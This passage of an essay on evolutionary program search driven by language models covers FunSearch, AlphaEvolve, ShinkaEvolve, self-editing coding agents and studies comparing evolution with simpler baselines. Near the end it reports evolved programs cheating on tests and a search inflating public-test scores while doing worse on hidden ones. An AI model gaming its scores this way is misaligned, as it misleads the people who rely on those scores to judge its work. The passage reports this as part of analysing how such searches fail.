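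The reply is reasonable but incomplete. The genomic bottleneck is severe for a human brain, whereas a growth program has almost nothing to compress in a network of 100 neurons. However, growth may also be harder to train in larger networks, because neurons have to stay different from one another through many more divisions. A convincing test would evolve direct, one-step and growing encodings on networks of increasing size, give each the same amount of computation, and count the evaluations each needs.

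## Evolutionary search with language models proposing the changes

A small genome makes evolutionary search easier by leaving fewer things to mutate. Language models also help, by making sensible guesses about what to change. The candidates are computer programs, which the model rewrites instead of the search altering them at random. Since 2023, such systems have improved on published results in mathematics and on code that Google's engineers had already tuned.

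### FunSearch

Researchers had already used language models as a source of mutations. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) reported the first discovery made this way on an established open problem, using FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind.

The problem concerns cap sets, which are collections of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 in which no three points add up to zero if 3 counts as 0. In two dimensions, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) form a cap set. Adding (2, 2) would break the rule, because (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) add up to (3, 3). It is easy to check whether a collection is a cap set but hard to find the largest one, and mathematicians know the maximum size only up to six dimensions.

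The researchers wrote a program that adds points in order of priority and skips any point that would break the rule. Only the function that sets the priorities evolved, and at first it gave every point the same priority. The loop has four steps:

1. The system picks two good programs from its database and puts them in a prompt, with the lower-scoring one first.
2. The language model continues the series by writing a third.
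3. An automatic test runs the new program, discards it if it fails, and otherwise scores it by the size of the cap set it builds.
4. The database stores the program on one of several "islands", which are populations that evolve separately. Every so often, the system clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each from a good program on a surviving island.

The islands keep the candidates varied, which prevents a single early success from taking over, as one did in Hillis's first runs. With about a million programs per experiment, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found it. FunSearch also evolved rules for packing items into bins as they arrive, which used 0.44 per cent too many bins, compared with about 4 per cent for two standard rules.

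### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch evolved one function of 10 to 20 lines. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite hundreds of lines across a whole file (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). The prompt contains earlier programs with their scores and can include background on the problem, and the model replies with a list of passages to replace. The system runs easy tests first to eliminate bad candidates before running harder ones. With stronger models and fuller prompts, it needs thousands of attempts, whereas FunSearch needed millions.

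AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply matrices. Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices in the ordinary way takes 8 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes 7, and applying it twice multiplies 4-by-4 matrices in 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for 4-by-4 matrices that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement of its kind in 56 years. It did so indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such methods by gradient descent. Fifteen successive changes turned a standard program into one that succeeded.

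| Area | What AlphaEvolve achieved |
|---|---|
| Over 50 open mathematical problems | Matched the best known result on about 75% and beat it on about 20% |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 593, up from 592 |
| Data-centre scheduling | Recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources |
| Training of Google's Gemini models | One key routine 23% faster, total training time 1% shorter |
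| Running a language model | The attention calculation 32% faster |
| Chip design | Removed unnecessary bits from a circuit, which other design software also caught later |

Hillis could not explain his evolved sorting networks, but AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule fits on one line. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest value of

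score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

If a job would take half of a machine's free processor capacity and half of its free memory, the score is −3. If it would take 10 per cent of the free processor capacity and 90 per cent of the free memory, the score is about −10. The rule therefore avoids filling a machine's memory while its processors are idle. Google chose this rule over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and because engineers could read and debug it. Evolved programs can evidently be easy to understand, at least when they are written by a model trained on human code.

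### Fewer attempts, paying customers and self-editing agents

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) built *ShinkaEvolve* to reduce the number of attempts further. It balances promising parent programs against neglected ones, rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones, and learns which of several language models to call. One test was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598, slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 2.63586, in 150 generations and for about $12.

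Google began selling AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that, among early users, the logistics company FM Logistic improved its warehouse routes by 10.4 per cent and the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of a large model after nearly 6,000 candidates. These are a seller's success stories, and they do not compare AlphaEvolve with simpler ways of asking the same language model for improvements.

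Other researchers have applied the loop to the program that does the rewriting. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes coding agents, which are language models equipped with tools and instructions for writing software. Each agent edits its own code to produce a new agent. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to an archive if it works. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement, but it uses tests instead of proofs. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The language model inside the agents and the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed the same.

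Some other systems have fewer of these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by the productivity of a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants, so a mediocre agent can be worth keeping if its descendants do well.

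### How much the evolutionary part contributes

Google tested both systems without evolution by giving the language model the same starting program every time and keeping the best result. AlphaEvolve did clearly worse this way on both problems tested. FunSearch had to build a set of 3,003 vectors that helps combine small cap sets into large ones. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports that the full system built the complete set in two of five runs, and the version without evolution never did.

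These tests show that building on earlier programs helps, but not that a database of varied candidates is the best way to do it. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, spending $20 per problem on each method. Repeated sampling, in which the model writes a new program from scratch each time, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other method shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck could account for some of these results.

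How people set up a problem mattered more than which method they chose. On one problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so the search covered a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. Expert advice in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found its circle packing in all three runs with the advice but in only one of three without it.

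In a larger comparison, *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave each method 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6, worth about $4, for each of 40 programming contest problems. The budget included every token the method read or wrote. "Refinement" here means that the model revises its best program after seeing its test results.

| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
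|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve, adapted | 27 | 1,402 |
| Repeated sampling | 96 | 1,426 |
| AIDE, which searches a tree of revisions | 47 | 1,429 |
| Refinement in one long chain | 36 | 1,458 |
| FlashEvolve, Xu's method: short refinements that build on the best program | 41 | 1,542 |
| Short refinements, each starting afresh | 54 | 1,560 |

The difference between the top two is well within the noise, but both are clearly ahead of repeated sampling and ShinkaEvolve. Programs from the archive filled almost half of each prompt ShinkaEvolve used to generate a new program, so it produced fewer programs on the same budget. Each new program also improved less on earlier ones. Even with twice the tokens, ShinkaEvolve scored 108 points below FlashEvolve. However, Xu's team had adapted ShinkaEvolve to their own test, and it might do better with other settings or a much larger budget.

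The simplest method that still builds on earlier attempts keeps only the best program so far and asks the language model for many changes to it. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, used this method with a small open model to beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing result in about 7,000 attempts. The method also narrowly beat AlphaEvolve on a second problem but fell well short of it on a third. On circle packing, it did better than both repeated sampling and random changes to the language model's weights.

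Some results favour evolution over prompting alone. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolved programs that divide up the capacity of a mobile network, allowing 64 proposals per run. Prompting alone gained little after the first few proposals, while all three evolutionary versions kept improving. The number of runs affects which evolutionary strategy looks best. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared three strategies on five tasks in *Evolution or Illusion?*. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty.

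On balance, keeping a good program and revising it usually helps. This is evolutionary search because it involves variation, scoring and selection, though the population can be as small as one. The evidence that archives, islands and crossing two parents help is much weaker, at least at budgets of a few dollars.

### What changes during a run

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve. Each run had 100 steps, but the best program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting program. About 30 per cent of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

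The most common type of edit changed a numerical setting, so Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only their numbers with a standard optimiser, allowing 24 tests each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program equalled or beat the best program from the whole run. The later part of such a run therefore often does work that an older, simpler method could do with less computation. Edits to an algorithm's structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score.

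There is also little sign that the largest AI discoveries of 2026 depended on an evolving archive. In *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, Shirobokov, who had earlier worked on AlphaEvolve, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) credit their results to teams of agents and to formal verification, in which a computer checks each step of an argument. Gideoni and his colleagues cite another 2026 study, on proving open theorems, in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. An agent that tests and revises its work is doing much the same as refinement, so proposing and testing may continue without the archive.

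### Mutations that are no longer blind

FunSearch's developers also tested whether the language model was necessary. They kept the score and the database but replaced the model with random changes, such as inserting an operation or swapping a variable. They tuned these changes by hand to try to let the search produce some of FunSearch's best programs, but kept finding operations they had left out. After more than 50 million programs, every run had stalled at least 240 vectors short of the full 3,003. With the language model, two runs in five completed the set within about 2.5 million programs.

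Informed mutations therefore reduced the number of candidates at least twentyfold on this problem, and perhaps far more, since the random search never finished. Shulman and Bostrom could not estimate this kind of reduction. But each informed mutation takes much more computation than a random one, and someone has to train the model first. The developers estimate that a search of two million programs with the open model StarCoder uses about 0.5 per cent of the energy it took to train StarCoder by gradient descent on human-written code.

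The language model's knowledge also makes it harder to tell what a search has discovered. Google's list of AlphaEvolve users includes a university laboratory whose search "independently rediscovered" a model of ageing from the 1990s, supposedly without knowledge of the literature. The language model's training data may well have included that model of ageing.

A language model that reads a program, its score and its error messages can often trace a weakness and propose a fix, much as Turing wanted his experimenter to do. AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes, is therefore closer to Turing's proposal than to how wolves evolved.

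The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, such as how faithfully individuals copy their traits and how smoothly fitness varies. Boudry and Friederich apply this idea to AI in *The Selfish Machine?*. AlphaEvolve satisfies all three of Lewontin's principles, since its programs vary, resemble their parents and leave different numbers of offspring. But the principles do not specify where the variation comes from or who does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich consider a process less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct the variation or the selection.

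| Process | Source of variation | What determines which candidates reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves | Random mutation and mixing of genes | Survival and mating, with nobody choosing |
| Hillis's sorting networks | Random mutation and mixing | Tests written by people, later evolved by parasites |
| FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | A language model that reads earlier programs | A test written by people |
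| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent itself, using a language model | Programming tests chosen by people |

Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. Boudry and Friederich reply that AI systems are more like domesticated animals, because people decide which ones to copy, and breeders have produced many gentle dogs. Guided selection matters most for that question because it determines which traits spread, but the source of variation can matter just as much for the speed of a search. Both versions of FunSearch used the same score, and changing only the source of the mutations determined whether the search succeeded.

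The success of these systems is weak evidence that blind selection could produce intelligence on a computer, because they start with a model that can already program, which developers trained by gradient descent. But it gives some support to the other version of the evolutionary argument, which relies on engineers finding better methods than nature's. An engineer who has a capable model can use this kind of search to improve parts of the next one, as Google did when it used AlphaEvolve to shorten Gemini's training.

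### What could score general intelligence?

All these systems need an automatic score, and Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out tasks that require experiments done by hand. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that even with an automatic score, experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions.

Evolution also exploits any gap between the score and what people want. Beck and colleagues had to add checks to their tests because programs were cheating. On one contest problem in Pelleriti's data, ShinkaEvolve improved its score on the public tests while losing 1,610 rating points on the hidden ones. A high score can also be due to chance. Gideoni and colleagues studied systems that evolve ways of combining several calls to a language model. The designs that won on one year's mathematics competition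 did over 10 percentage points worse on the next year's. The second competition was probably harder, but a majority vote among the model's answers lost only about 5 points and outscored all the evolved designs.

These are narrow tasks with clear answers. A score for general intelligence would have to predict how well a system handles problems that nobody thought to include. One could use a wide range of tests and keep replacing them, perhaps with tests that evolve like Hillis's parasites, or have a language model judge the systems. AlphaEvolve already allows a language model to judge qualities that are hard to define, such as simplicity, but a judge may not recognise abilities well beyond its own. Natural selection worked without such a judge, but testing each animal took a lifetime.

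Scoring would also take a lot of computation if each candidate were a design for a new frontier model. At about 10²⁷ FLOP per training run, a thousand candidates would take 10³⁰ FLOP, which is far below Cotra's 10⁴¹ but a thousand times the largest run so far. Developers could train small versions instead, provided that the designs that do best at a small scale also do best at a large one. When AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training, it didn't need to train a model to score each candidate, because the score was the running time of a single routine.
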